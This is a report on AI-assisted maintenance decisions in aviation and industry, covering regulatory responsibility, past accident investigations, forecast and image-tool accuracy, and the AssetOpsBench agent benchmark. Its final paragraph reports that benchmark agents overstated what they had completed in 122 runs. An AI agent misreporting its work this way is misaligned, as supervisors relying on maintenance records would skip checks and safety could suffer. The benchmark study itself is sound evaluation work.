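# AI-guided decisions in aerospace and industrial maintenance: trust, explanation, verification and audit

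## Which maintenance decisions does AI influence, and who is responsible for them?

Maintenance keeps aircraft, turbines, compressors and other machines fit for use after they leave the factory. It covers inspection, repair, overhaul, replacement of parts and the correction of defects. Much of it is routine, but a decision to inspect, repair, replace or release equipment, or to defer work on it, is safety-critical if a wrong decision could directly endanger life. Examples include whether a cracked part can stay in service and whether an inspection can wait another week.

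Artificial intelligence now informs maintenance decisions. Some software forecasts component failures from sensor readings, some marks possible damage in photographs and scans, and some answers technicians' questions using manuals and repair records. The forecasts support predictive maintenance, which means scheduling work based on a component's predicted condition rather than on fixed intervals alone. Legal responsibility stays with people and organisations, who divide it fairly precisely among themselves. How an AI output can affect an aircraft depends on which of them receives it.

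### One defect, from log entry to signature

Suppose an airline captain sees the hydraulic pressure fluctuate on approach. After landing, the captain describes the fault in the technical log, which records the aircraft's flights, defects and repairs, and signs the entry. In Europe, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014), since amended many times, sets the rules for what happens next. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the regulation's first annex with its own guidance in *Annex I (Part-M)*.

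EASA holds the airline, as operator, "ultimately responsible and, therefore, accountable" for the airworthiness of its aircraft. To meet this responsibility, the airline needs a continuing airworthiness management organisation, usually its own engineering department or one it shares with other airlines in its group. This organisation manages the maintenance programme, which lists every scheduled task and how often it is due. The UK CAA's *CAMO.A.315 Continuing airworthiness management*, the British version of the rule, likewise requires the organisation to ensure that the programme is developed and controlled. The organisation therefore decides what work is due, but the aviation authority approves the programme and its amendments, either directly or through a procedure it has already accepted.

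When a fault appears that the maintenance programme does not cover, a technician must trace it using approved maintenance data, meaning the manuals, limits and instructions that the organisation is legally bound to follow. Under Part-M these include the authority's own requirements, airworthiness directives (mandatory safety orders for a type of aircraft) and the instructions of the company that holds the design approval. The technician may use "only applicable current maintenance data". A language model's answer therefore does not count as maintenance data, even if it is correct, and can at most lead the technician to the right page of the approved data. The maintenance organisation must also copy the data accurately on to its work cards or refer precisely to the task in the manual. If the manual is wrong or ambiguous, the organisation must record the problem and notify the manual's author.

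The next decision is whether to repair the fault now or fly with it. The limits are in the maintenance data or the minimum equipment list, which states what may be out of order on a flight and under what conditions. Nobody may defer the repair of a defect that affects safe operation unless the operator agrees and follows a procedure that the authority has approved. Under EASA's guidance, whoever defers a repair should also consider the combined effect of all the deferred defects on that aircraft. A forecasting model that covers one hydraulic pump cannot assess that effect, because it does not take in the other open items in the log.

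An approved maintenance organisation then does the work. It may be part of the airline or a separate company under contract, and it is responsible for the tasks it performs. The last step is release to service, in which an authorised person signs a certificate stating that the maintenance was done properly and the aircraft may be used. Sofema's *145.A.50 — Certification of maintenance*, a training firm's summary of the European rule, describes the certificate as confirmation that the work followed both the regulation and the applicable maintenance data.

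Under the regulation, the signatories, called certifying staff, must be at least 21 years old, keep up recent practical experience and stay within a written authorisation from their organisation. After a major hangar check on an airliner, licensed support staff make sure that every task meets the required standard. The person who signs for the whole aircraft then assesses the effect of any work left undone, and either requires the work to be done or agrees with the operator to defer it.

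Data on the defect remains useful after the defect has been dealt with. The continuing-airworthiness organisation has to watch for recurring faults and for components that technicians remove earlier than planned, and it adjusts the maintenance programme accordingly. A serious structural crack would also have required a report to the authority and the design holder within 72 hours.

A hypothetical refinery with a large gas compressor shows how industrial sites ordinarily divide maintenance work. Reliability engineers set the inspection intervals using the manufacturer's manual, legal requirements and the plant's experience. If a bearing runs hot, the control room reports it and a reliability engineer assesses the reading. On that engineer's advice, the operations manager decides whether to stop the compressor or run it until the next planned shutdown. If it is stopped, operations staff isolate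 it and issue a permit to work, and fitters change the bearing. A maintenance supervisor then signs the work order, and the shift supervisor accepts the compressor back and restarts it.

The roles closely match those in aviation. The reliability engineers correspond to the continuing-airworthiness organisation, and the fitters to the approved maintenance organisation. The final sign-off differs more. In a plant like this one, the owner's procedures largely determine who may sign, and the manager who weighs the risk of keeping the equipment running may also have a production target to meet.

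### What the AI systems take in and put out

**Failure forecasts** start from sensor data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* gives the example of a slight rise in engine vibration, or a slow change in hydraulic pressure, that would not trigger action by itself. A model compares the trend with the history of similar aircraft and estimates whether the part is deteriorating. The output may be an alert, a probability of failure or an estimate of remaining useful life (the time or number of cycles before a component no longer meets its requirements). The continuing-airworthiness organisation receives this output before anyone has opened a work order. In the hydraulic case, a good forecast would have arrived some weeks before the captain's log entry.

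According to the magazine, forecasts let operators replace parts on their actual condition "instead of strictly following fixed maintenance intervals". European rules make it easier to add maintenance work than to remove it, although much of the saving that vendors advertise depends on removing it. An operator may propose extra tasks or shorter intervals at its own discretion. To lengthen the interval of a safety-related task, it needs supporting data and the authority's direct approval, and cannot use the accepted-procedure route. Some parts, such as certain turbine discs, must be permanently removed from the aircraft at a mandatory life limit, even if a model predicts that they could last another thousand cycles.

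Vendors' claims about forecasts also need careful reading. Boeing has advertised "up to 90% precision and recall" for forecasts from its Insight Accelerator product, a best-case figure chosen by the seller. By May 2026, Boeing had signed a memorandum of understanding with Shift5, which makes onboard data hardware, to detect aircraft faults in near real time. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing, Shift5 Partner on Aircraft Fault, Cyber Detection*, the partners would begin by exploring uses on the C-17 military transport, so any resulting system was still some way from service.

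**Damage detection in images** is part of the inspection itself. Software marks areas that may show a dent, a crack, corrosion or a lightning strike in photographs, often taken by a drone flying around the parked aircraft, or in X-ray, ultrasonic or thermal images of a part's interior. A person then measures the damage and compares it with the limits in the repair data. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that many operators combine such software with drones and that inspectors still determine whether the aircraft is airworthy. The report names no airline, so it is weaker evidence of how widely the tools are used than of how they work. EASA's guidance on machine learning includes worked examples of detecting damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images and of scheduling corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft has flown.

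**Language-model assistants** take a question in ordinary language, together with manuals, work orders and log entries, and produce text such as an answer, a list of likely causes, a draft work card or a recommendation. An assistant becomes an agent when it can also act, for instance by searching the records unprompted or opening a work order. Assistants can be used at any stage of the maintenance process, whereas forecasts and image tools each have a natural place in it. A planner, a technician on the tarmac and the person about to sign the release could all ask the same program questions, and a wrong answer would have quite different consequences in each case.

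Boeing's Dataliner is a data platform, though it could easily be mistaken for such an assistant. Boeing unveiled it on 20 October 2026, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Boeing lance Dataliner, une nouvelle plateforme d’IA pour la maintenance aéronautique* (2026). Boeing says Dataliner connects an airline's scattered records of aircraft condition, maintenance history and operations across the fleet, adds Boeing's engineering knowledge, and makes the result available through applications and analytics. Microsoft supplied much of the technology.

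Press accounts differ from Boeing's own description on two points. Le Journal de l'Aviation describes the aim as centralising airlines' data, but Boeing stresses that airlines can keep the data in their own environments and need not gather it on a single platform. AviationPros' *Boeing Announces New AI-Powered Platform for Aircraft Data Management, Simplifying Maintenance* lists a "TechOps AI Agent" as new, but Boeing says Dataliner "supports the development of" that agent. Boeing's announcement names no airline customer and gives no performance figures. Its promises of smarter decisions and earlier warning of risks are claims about what customers may gain.

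Boeing writes manuals that airlines must follow, and it also sells analysis that they are free to ignore. Part-M counts "other maintenance instructions" from the holder of an aircraft's design approval as maintenance data. It is unclear whether an answer from Boeing's forthcoming agent would qualify. A cautious reading is that it would not, unless Boeing published it as an instruction under its approval. Technicians may miss this distinction if the manual and the chat window carry the same logo.

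Aer Lingus provides firmer evidence of use. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* reported that by June 2026 the airline was deploying a platform called AISmartPlan in its operations. The tool is used for planning, before technicians work on the aircraft. The roll-out shows that the airline found the tool worth adopting, but not that it makes better plans.

### A gearbox inspection and 50 flight hours

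An invented case illustrates how responsibility is divided. A helicopter carries workers to offshore platforms. Its maintenance programme requires a main gearbox inspection within a few flight hours, but the next convenient hangar slot is later than that. A planner in the continuing-airworthiness organisation asks a language-model assistant about the problem. The assistant reads the gearbox vibration data and the relevant chapter of the manual, reports that vibration is steady and below the limit, and recommends deferring the inspection by 50 flight hours.

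Before accepting the recommendation, the planner has to check that the rules permit the 50-hour delay and that the gearbox will last through it. The first check takes a few minutes, because the maintenance programme states how far each interval may vary. If 50 hours exceeds that margin, any postponement has to follow a procedure agreed with the authority. Whether the gearbox will last is much harder to check, because the most direct test of its condition is the inspection that the assistant proposes to postpone.

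How much of a decision the assistant takes over depends on the form of its output. It informs the decision if it only shows the planner the vibration trend and the manual's limit, and recommends one if it proposes the 50 hours. It would make the decision if it moved the due date in the planning system and nobody reviewed the change. EASA classifies AI applications on a similar scale, from assisting a human to advanced automation.

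A system can move along this scale while its label stays the same. An image tool may officially only assist the inspector, but if the inspector looks closely at the marked areas and skips the rest, the tool in practice determines which parts of the aircraft's skin get a close look. A forecasting model has a similar effect when it raises no alert and engineers therefore assume that nothing is wrong. It is safer to judge who decides by what a person examines after the system has given its output than by the product description.

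The assistant can be wrong in two ways. The first is a miss, a real fault that the system does not report. If a bearing inside the gearbox is breaking up in a way that the vibration sensors do not register, the helicopter flies up to 50 more hours with the fault, or ten days of carrying passengers at five hours a day. The gearbox drives the main rotor, so if it fails in flight, everyone on board may die.

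Now suppose that the gearbox is healthy, but the assistant warns of a fault and recommends an immediate inspection. This false alarm takes the aircraft out of service for a day or more, and the operator pays for the work. It also adds risk, because technicians have to disturb a sound gearbox and may make a mistake when reassembling it. European rules treat such work as a critical maintenance task when an error in it could directly endanger the flight. Still, a false alarm and a missed fault are far from equally serious, so the system should not be tuned simply to minimize the total number of errors.

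Four activities bear on whether anyone should rely on the assistant, and people often run them together:

- **Verification** is checking, with evidence, that a system meets its stated requirements. Here engineers could give the assistant the data from past gearboxes whose true condition they know from later strip-downs.
- **Audit** is an examination of records and system behaviour by someone independent of those who built or used the system. An auditor might reconstruct which revision of the manual the assistant had in front of it and who accepted the deferral.
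- **Monitoring** is the continuing measurement of inputs, outputs and results while the system is in use, for example by comparing every deferral with what the postponed inspection eventually found.
- **Explanation** is information offered to show why the model gave its output. The assistant's remark about steady vibration is one. It may be true of the data and still have played no part in producing the recommendation.

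## What do past accidents show about relying on inspections and monitoring systems?

Technicians relied on sensors, scans and automatic alarms long before these used AI, and accident investigators have recorded in detail how that reliance can fail. In each of five cases from 2005 to 2025, none involving AI, something went wrong at a different point between the first sign of a fault and the decision to keep the equipment running.

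### A metal particle taken for plating

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter, G-REDL, was flying passengers from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke up and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died. In *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (2011), inspectors Jarvis and Sleight of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the failure to a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of eight that circle inside the gearbox's epicyclic module.

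Vibration sensors and magnetic plugs monitored the helicopter's gearbox. The plugs caught loose metal in the oil and registered a warning when a piece bridged two electrical contacts. On 24 March the system recorded 667 warnings from the plug in the epicyclic module, but nobody on the ground saw them. The data card had not closed down properly, possibly because it was full, so the ground computer stored the data but displayed no alert. The operator had seen this fault before but did not know its full consequences. After 170 more warnings the next day, an engineer removed the plug and found one particle, about 2.9 by 0.8 millimetres.

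The engineers had some reason not to be alarmed, because the operator had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and that job sometimes leaves stray particles behind. They compared the particle with written descriptions in a general procedure that had no photographs, and took it for silver or cadmium plating, which the procedure listed as "unimportant". The particle had come from the gear that later failed.

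They also asked the manufacturer for advice, because the vibration data showed an odd trend on a different gear. The trend turned out to be an error in the ground system. According to the manufacturer, its specialist understood that the particles had turned up in the main part of the gearbox. He emailed some checks and said the helicopter could fly the next morning if they showed nothing abnormal. The engineers assumed that the email covered everything. They didn't consult the manual task for a particle in the epicyclic module, which required removing the module and searching the magnets inside it. The operator then cancelled its plan to replace the gearbox.

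Identifying the misidentified particle correctly might have done little to prevent the accident. A single steel particle of that size was within limits, and the procedure called for close monitoring over the next 25 flying hours. The engineers checked the plugs at every return to Aberdeen anyway and found nothing more. The gear failed 36 flying hours after the particle was found. Removing the module would have offered a better chance of finding more particles, although Jarvis and Sleight say only that more may have been on the magnets.

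### A gear that gave no warning

The manufacturer, now Airbus Helicopters, tightened its limits on gearbox particles in July 2009. Under the new limits, described in Aerossurance's *Super Puma Epicyclic Gear Health Monitoring Background*, operators had to remove the gearbox if they found a single particle longer than 2 millimetres. The particle found on G-REDL would have grounded the helicopter under these limits.

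The new limits did not prevent the loss of LN-OJF, a closely related EC225 whose rotor detached near Turøy, Norway, on 29 April 2016, killing all 13 people on board. In its *Report on the air accident near Turøy* (2018), the Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN) found that a second-stage planet gear had again fractured from fatigue. It concluded that the cracks began at a tiny pit on the gear's surface and grew beneath it until the gear broke, and that none of the helicopter's monitoring systems gave any warning.

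Airbus Helicopters told the investigators that its primary way of detecting a failing planet gear relied on the gear shedding metal first, according to Aerossurance. A crack below the surface may release very little metal before the gear breaks, and a stricter limit on particles cannot help if none reach the detector. European certification rules for large helicopters set no performance standard for these detectors, so AIBN (2018) asked EASA to introduce one. AIBN also warned that it "might not be possible" to design a sufficiently effective warning system for such parts. This cautious warning applies to one kind of gearbox, and a new sensor could make it outdated. Until then, safety depends on making the gear stronger or replacing gears well before they are likely to crack.

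### Scans marked "paint"

On 13 February 2018, a fan blade snapped in the right engine of United Airlines flight 1175, a Boeing 777 approaching Honolulu with 378 people on board. The pilots landed safely. A crack in the blade had left a visible trace years earlier.

The engine's maker, Pratt & Whitney, had scanned the blade in 2010 and 2015 using thermal acoustic imaging. This method vibrates the hollow titanium blade with sound so that the faces of any crack rub together and warm up, and a thermal sensor detects the heat. A computer processes the images, and an inspector judges them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reviewed the records, and its *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021) describes a small indication in 2010 where the crack originated and a larger one in the same area in 2015. Both times, the inspectors attributed the indication to a defect in the paint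 used for the scan.

The shop had two inspectors, each with about 40 hours of on-the-job training. Certification in ultrasonic inspection, a more established method, takes 40 classroom hours and 1,600 hours of practical experience. Pratt & Whitney did not have to set up a formal programme because it still classed its method as a "new and emerging technology", although it had introduced the method about 13 years earlier and inspected more than 9,000 blades with it. The company did offer training, but kept these two inspectors from attending so that they could clear a backlog of blades.

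Inspectors could also learn little from the work itself. When an inspector rejected a blade, engineers examined it further but never told the inspector whether it was cracked. The NTSB listed this lack of feedback as a contributing cause. Feedback on rejected blades would still have shown inspectors only their false alarms and not the cracks they missed, because the blades with missed cracks went back into engines. The blade in this accident flew another 1,464 cycles, roughly one per flight, before it broke.

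After the failure, Pratt & Whitney reviewed the scans of all 9,606 blades it had inspected. In February 2021, a blade broke on United flight 328, another 777, shortly after take-off from Denver. Fortune (2023) reports that software had found two "low-level indications" in that blade at an overhaul in 2016, and that an inspector decided they were camera noise or loose grit. If the review covered every blade, it included those images but evidently did not lead anyone to withdraw the blade. The NTSB also criticised the inspection intervals, then 6,500 flights, as too long (*United Airlines Flight 328 Boeing 777 Engine*).

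### A frozen gauge and a disabled switch

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, followed the failure of a tank's level gauge. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling tank 912 with petrol at 550 cubic metres an hour. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), the gauge stuck at about 3 a.m. while the petrol kept flowing. By 5.20, when the tank should have been full, nearly 1,300 cubic metres had gone in without changing the gauge's reading. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded. CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report* puts the number of injured at 43.

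The tank gauge at Buncefield had stuck intermittently since the tank was serviced in August, TWinFM reports, and neither the site's managers nor its maintenance contractors responded effectively. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) lists 14 faults in three months and notes that defects were not communicated.

The backup was an independent high-level switch, which should have stopped the filling by itself. The tank's original switch could not be checked. The one in place in 2005 had a lever that let staff test it, but the lever also made it possible to leave the switch disabled, and a padlock was needed to hold it in the working position. The supplier did not communicate the need for a padlock, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011), and the switch was inoperable on the night of the accident.

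One pattern of poor upkeep could disable both the gauge and the switch, because both depended on the same site management and apparently on the same contractors. They were nominally independent, since the switch did not use the gauge's reading.

### A known defect classed as harmless

On 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976, a cargo plane, lost its left engine and the pylon that held the engine to the wing while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane crashed, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes a broken bearing race, a steel ring in the mount between the pylon and wing, with fatigue cracks that had started around its whole circumference.

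In a 2011 service letter, Boeing told operators that these rings had failed four times on three aircraft, but judged that such a failure would not endanger a flight. It referred them to a visual inspection, normally done every 60 months, to check for a ring protruding from its housing. In the earlier cases the ring had moved out only after breaking in two, so the inspection could find a broken ring but was unlikely to find a growing crack. Boeing recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with a redesigned version but did not prohibit operators from fitting the old design again. After the crash, UPS found displaced rings on three of its 26 other MD-11s (Lee, 2026, *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*).

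Evidence at an NTSB hearing in May 2026 showed that Boeing's flawed analysis of a 2002 incident had masked the significance of nine later ones, Aviation Week reported. Officials from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged that they had misunderstood the risk. According to Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, UPS had never required the detailed inspections needed to spot the problem and told the NTSB that this was because Boeing had wrongly called the failure harmless. Yet McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft's original maker, had called failures of this kind of ring a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin, a former investigator told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

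The inspection interval may have made matters worse. *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, a guest opinion piece in AVweb, argues that Boeing got the bearing's interval extended from 19,900 to 29,260 flight cycles, although bearings had failed well before the shorter limit. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and in July 2026 its final report looked unlikely before the end of the year.

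Before 2009, the Super Puma's manufacturer had similarly decided that damage to the bearing surface of a planet gear would not endanger the helicopter, so it did not routinely send gears with such damage to its laboratory. The laboratory did examine one that an operator had removed in 2005, but overlooked its cracks. In both cases, a belief about a defect's consequences determined how hard anyone looked for it, as it did in the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

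### What a better model could have changed

Investigators tested a better model on only one of these five failures, so whether one would have prevented any of them is mostly a matter of inference. They had GE Aviation run G-REDL's vibration data through an anomaly detector, which models normal vibration from a fleet of healthy gearboxes and flags data that does not fit. The method had outperformed the existing fixed alarm limits in trials for the UK CAA, but it found no sign of the failing gear in G-REDL's data.

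Errors in the monitoring system had made some of the bearing measurements invalid, which weakens the result. But a separate review of cases in which the surface of these gears had flaked also found no change in vibration. If the sensors did not pick up the damage, a more capable model working from the same data would probably have missed it too. Jarvis and Sleight thought that laboratory analysis of the oil, which the manufacturer had stopped supporting in 1986, may have helped to reveal the deterioration, though it is unknown whether it would have caught the crack in LN-OJF.

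The fan blade failures are the strongest argument for a better model. Software could have compared the 2010 and 2015 scans and detected that the mark had grown without moving, which would be odd for a flaw in the paint used for scanning. But to train such software, someone has to establish which marks were cracks, because a model trained on the inspectors' verdicts would have learned to classify this one as a paint flaw. Better detection would not have been enough for flight 328 either, because the software did flag the blade and a person dismissed the result. Experiments on over-reliance usually study the opposite error, in which people accept an incorrect result from software.

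The gauging system at Buncefield could already compare a tank's intended movement with its actual movement and raise an alarm, without machine learning. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, records that this function was apparently not set up correctly for tank 912. An AI monitor could have detected the same mismatch, but someone would still have had to connect it and act on its alarms. It could not have detected the disabled switch without data on the switch's condition. A second AI model would be a similarly weak backup if it read the same sensors as the first.

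Software that searched service reports could have grouped the MD-11 bearing failures early and prompted someone to ask how serious they were, but Boeing had grouped four of them by 2011 and still drew the wrong conclusion. A language-model assistant asked about the bearing could have quoted Boeing's letter accurately and repeated the mistake in it. If the assistant had also retrieved the 1980 bulletin, an engineer using it would have seen that the two documents conflicted, but Boeing or the FAA would still have had to work out which was right.

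## How accurate are the AI systems used in maintenance?

A failure forecast can be several flights too early or too late, an image tool can miss a crack, and a language-model assistant can quote the wrong page of a manual. Researchers measure these errors in different ways. Many published scores come from simulated engines, laboratory rigs and exam questions, so they do not apply directly to a fleet in service, where failures are rare and conditions vary.

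### Early and late forecasts

Predicting a failure too late is more dangerous than predicting it too early. Suppose a model predicts that a pump will last another 80 flights. If the pump fails after 60, the prediction was 20 flights late, and an airline that relied on it would still have the pump installed when it failed, possibly in flight. If the pump would have lasted 100 flights, the prediction was 20 flights early, and the airline wastes money and labor by replacing a sound pump too soon.

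The most common measure of error, the root-mean-square error, does not distinguish early predictions from late ones. Researchers calculate it by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring removes the sign, so a model whose predictions are always 20 flights early gets the same score as one whose predictions are always 20 flights late.

NASA's C-MAPSS data, a standard test for forecasting models, have a scoring rule that penalizes late predictions more than early ones. Let *d* be the predicted life minus the actual life, in cycles. In the form that researchers commonly use, a late prediction adds e^(*d*/10) − 1 to the score and an early one adds e^(−*d*/13) − 1, so a lower total is better. A prediction 20 cycles late adds 6.4, and one 20 cycles early adds 3.7. At 50 cycles the penalties are 147 and 46. One engine predicted 50 cycles late adds as much to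 the score as 23 engines predicted 20 cycles late. The numbers 10 and 13 are conventions, and for a part whose failure could kill people they probably understate how much worse a late prediction is than an early one.

The engines in the C-MAPSS data are simulated. Each one starts in working order and deteriorates until it fails, and the model has to predict how many cycles remain from sensor readings that stop some time before the failure. Researchers use simulated data because few real records cover a machine's whole decline. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) explains that operators rarely let equipment run until it fails completely.

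Li, Ding and Sun, in *Remaining useful life estimation in prognostics using deep convolution neural networks* (2018), tested a neural network on all four parts of the data set. On engines with one operating condition and one type of fault, its root-mean-square error was 12.6 cycles. Adding a second type of fault left the error at 12.6, but with six operating conditions it rose to 22.4 cycles for one type of fault and 23.3 for two. Later models have lower errors on the same data, but the pattern is a concern for airlines because their engines work at changing altitudes, speeds and temperatures.

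Many researchers also make the task easier by treating every engine with more than about 125 cycles left as if it had exactly 125. This is reasonable because a healthy engine's sensor readings contain little information about a distant failure. But readers can learn almost nothing from the resulting error about whether a model can distinguish an engine with 130 cycles left from one with 300, a distinction that would be useful to a planner arranging hangar slots months ahead.

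### Test bearings that were also in the training data

Case Western Reserve University's bearing data, another standard test, come from real hardware. Engineers cut small pits into bearings with electric sparks, ran the bearings on a motor and recorded the vibration. A model has to detect from a short stretch of the recording whether the bearing is damaged and, if so, where.

Researchers have often cut each recording into short pieces and divided the pieces at random between training and testing. Pieces of the same recording, from the same bearing, then end up in both sets, so information from the test reaches the model during training. This is called leakage. The model can score well by recognising the vibration of that particular bearing, including the effect of how it sits in the rig, without having learned what damage looks like in other bearings. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox drew attention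 to the problem in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (2022) and found that accuracy fell when the data were divided more strictly.

A near-perfect score is poor evidence that a model will work on a new bearing if data from each bearing was split randomly between the training and test sets. A fairer test keeps all the data from any one bearing in the same set. The equivalent for an airline is to test the model on aircraft whose data was not used in training and, if the vendor wants to sell it elsewhere, on another operator's fleet.

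Hamilton and Ali reviewed five years of work in settings such as commercial buildings, pharmaceutical plants and semiconductor factories. They concluded that deep learning is generally more accurate than rules written by experts, which tend to produce many false alarms. They list weak performance in new environments among the main obstacles to using learned models. Deep learning also needs large amounts of labelled data, which a plant with few failures lacks. Their review therefore supports using learned models more strongly where data are plentiful than on a gearbox type that has failed twice.

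The data can also differ between testing and daily use. Full-resolution flight recordings are too large to send to the ground fast enough for live alerts, so a model tested on complete recordings may have to work from less detailed data if an airline wants warnings before landing.

### Rare failures and false alerts

Even a model that does well on unfamiliar aircraft can produce mostly false alerts, because few components fail. Suppose an airline group monitors 100,000 components, of which 10 will fail during the forecast period. A model with a sensitivity of 90% detects 9 of those 10. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the healthy components, it produces about 1,000 false alerts.

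| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fail | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of roughly 1,009 alerts are real, or 0.9%. Technicians would have to investigate about 112 alerts for every real fault, and the model would still miss one failing component. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

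The model's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common failures are in the test. If developers tested this model on 500 failing and 500 healthy components, it would raise 450 correct alerts and 5 false ones. They could truthfully report a precision of 99%, even though more than 99% of the model's alerts in the fleet would be false.

Boeing advertises "up to 90% precision and recall" (recall is another name for sensitivity). In the example, a model that found 9 of the 10 failing parts would reach 90% precision only if it raised no more than one false alarm among the 99,990 healthy parts, about a thousandth of the assumed false-alarm rate. This is possible if a part shows very clear signs before it fails, and much easier if the part fails often. A buyer therefore needs to know which component the figure describes, how many failures the test included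 and how many healthy components the model monitored.

Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but usually increases misses. A second test on the flagged components can help more. If it also had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 8 real faults and 10 false alarms would remain flagged, and about 2 of the 10 failing parts would be missed. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors, so an oil sample or a physical inspection is likely to add more than a second model that uses the same vibration data.

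How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what each one leads to. A thousand extra checks of a sensor trend may be manageable, but opening a thousand gearboxes would be ruinously expensive.

In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Such reporting is good evidence that false alerts matter in daily work, but establishing how often a particular system is wrong requires counts of its alerts, confirmed faults and unpredicted failures.

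Vendors' announcements tend to give figures other than accuracy rates. Safran, the French aerospace manufacturer, spent two years developing and testing its FleetLife service on more than 600,000 flights by 10 airlines, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft*. Safran said the work had shown operational benefits, but its announcement gave no figures for reduced delays or downtime. The number of flights shows that the service has run at scale, but judging its accuracy would also require the number of faults that arose on those flights and the number that FleetLife caught. Even an operator that wants to publish such counts would find them hard to produce, because when technicians remove a part early, they can't observe whether it would have failed.

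### Damage in images

An image tool's score depends on whether testers count misses per image or per defect. Suppose an inspector photographs 20 dents from five angles each, producing 100 images. A tool that finds each dent in three of its five images has a miss rate of 40% per image and zero per dent. Another tool that misses two dents in all five of their images and finds the other 18 every time has a miss rate of only 10% per image, but it leaves two dents unreported. The count per dent matters more for the decision to release the aircraft.

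False alarms also add up over a whole aircraft. If a drone takes 2,000 photographs and the tool wrongly marks 2% of those without damage, an inspector has about 40 undamaged places to check. That may be acceptable for a faster inspection, provided the inspector still looks at the unmarked areas.

The number of real defects in a test limits what it can show about a tool's accuracy. If a tool finds all 60 cracks in a trial, its true miss rate could still be almost 5%, because a tool that misses one crack in 20 has about a 5% chance of finding 60 in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 cracks without a miss. Cracked parts are scarce, so 300 real cracks of one type can take years to collect. A tool may also find every long crack but few short ones, so probability-of-detection trials measure performance at each crack size.

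Test data can leak into the training set at least as easily with photographs as with bearing data. Overlapping pictures of one dent can land in both sets, so the model only has to recognise a dent it was trained on. Pictures of new dents on the same aircraft are a better test, but they still share the paint, hangar lighting and camera of the training pictures. For an airline about to use the tool in its own hangar, results from aircraft and sites that contributed no training images are much stronger evidence.

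The testers also need to know which parts were really damaged. Agreement with inspectors measures accuracy only where the inspectors were right. If an image tool had been tested against the verdicts of Pratt & Whitney's fan-blade inspectors, it would have been marked wrong for detecting the crack that they mistook for a paint flaw. Cutting a part open or examining it with a more sensitive method gives stronger evidence of whether it is cracked, and the testers need to do this for some of the parts that passed as well as those that failed.

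### Language models on industrial equipment

Language models are used for a wider range of maintenance work than forecasting or image tools, so their tests have to cover more than one skill. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing the 141 tasks in *AssetOpsBench*, which concern four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. The benchmark's data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how equipment fails and about 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years. To complete a task, a language model directs four specialised programs, which handle sensor data, failure types, forecasts and work orders.

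One task asks for the predicted energy use of Chiller 9 in a particular week. The chiller was not running in the preceding days, so its power readings are zero. The correct response is that there is not enough data for a forecast. A model that produces a plausible number fails the task, even if it carries out the steps well.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks when it could call one program at a time and react to each result. It retrieved the right data in 77% of them, which suggests that some failures came after retrieval. When it had to write a full plan before starting, it completed 38%. None of the seven models completed more than 70% in the main comparison.

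A language model, llama-4-maverick, graded the answers. Patel and colleagues chose it after comparing candidate judges with four human experts on 40 tasks; gpt-4.1 had matched the experts only 69% of the time. But llama-4-maverick was also one of the seven models tested. When the researchers let the specialised programs ask for clarification, its completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, just above gpt-4.1's. That lead means little, because llama-4-maverick graded its own answers and gpt-4.1's score was from before the change. The seven-point gain is better evidence that allowing questions helps, because the model tested and the judge stayed the same.

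Scores also varied so much between types of work that an average would be a poor guide to any one of them. The smaller model llama-3-70b completed 20 of 23 forecasting tasks but only 7 of 36 involving work orders, and IBM's granite-3-8b completed 19 of the forecasting tasks and 2 of the work-order tasks. In tests on other equipment, agents completed 26.7% of 15 tasks about compressor faults in metro trains, while experts judged the results correct for more than 90% of 42 tasks from a live industrial deployment.

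An automated review of the agents' runs found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed, and 160 in which it recovered badly from an error. Overstatement is a particular problem in maintenance because the next person often relies on the record of what has been done. For example, a supervisor who reads "sensor history checked" has no reason to repeat the check.

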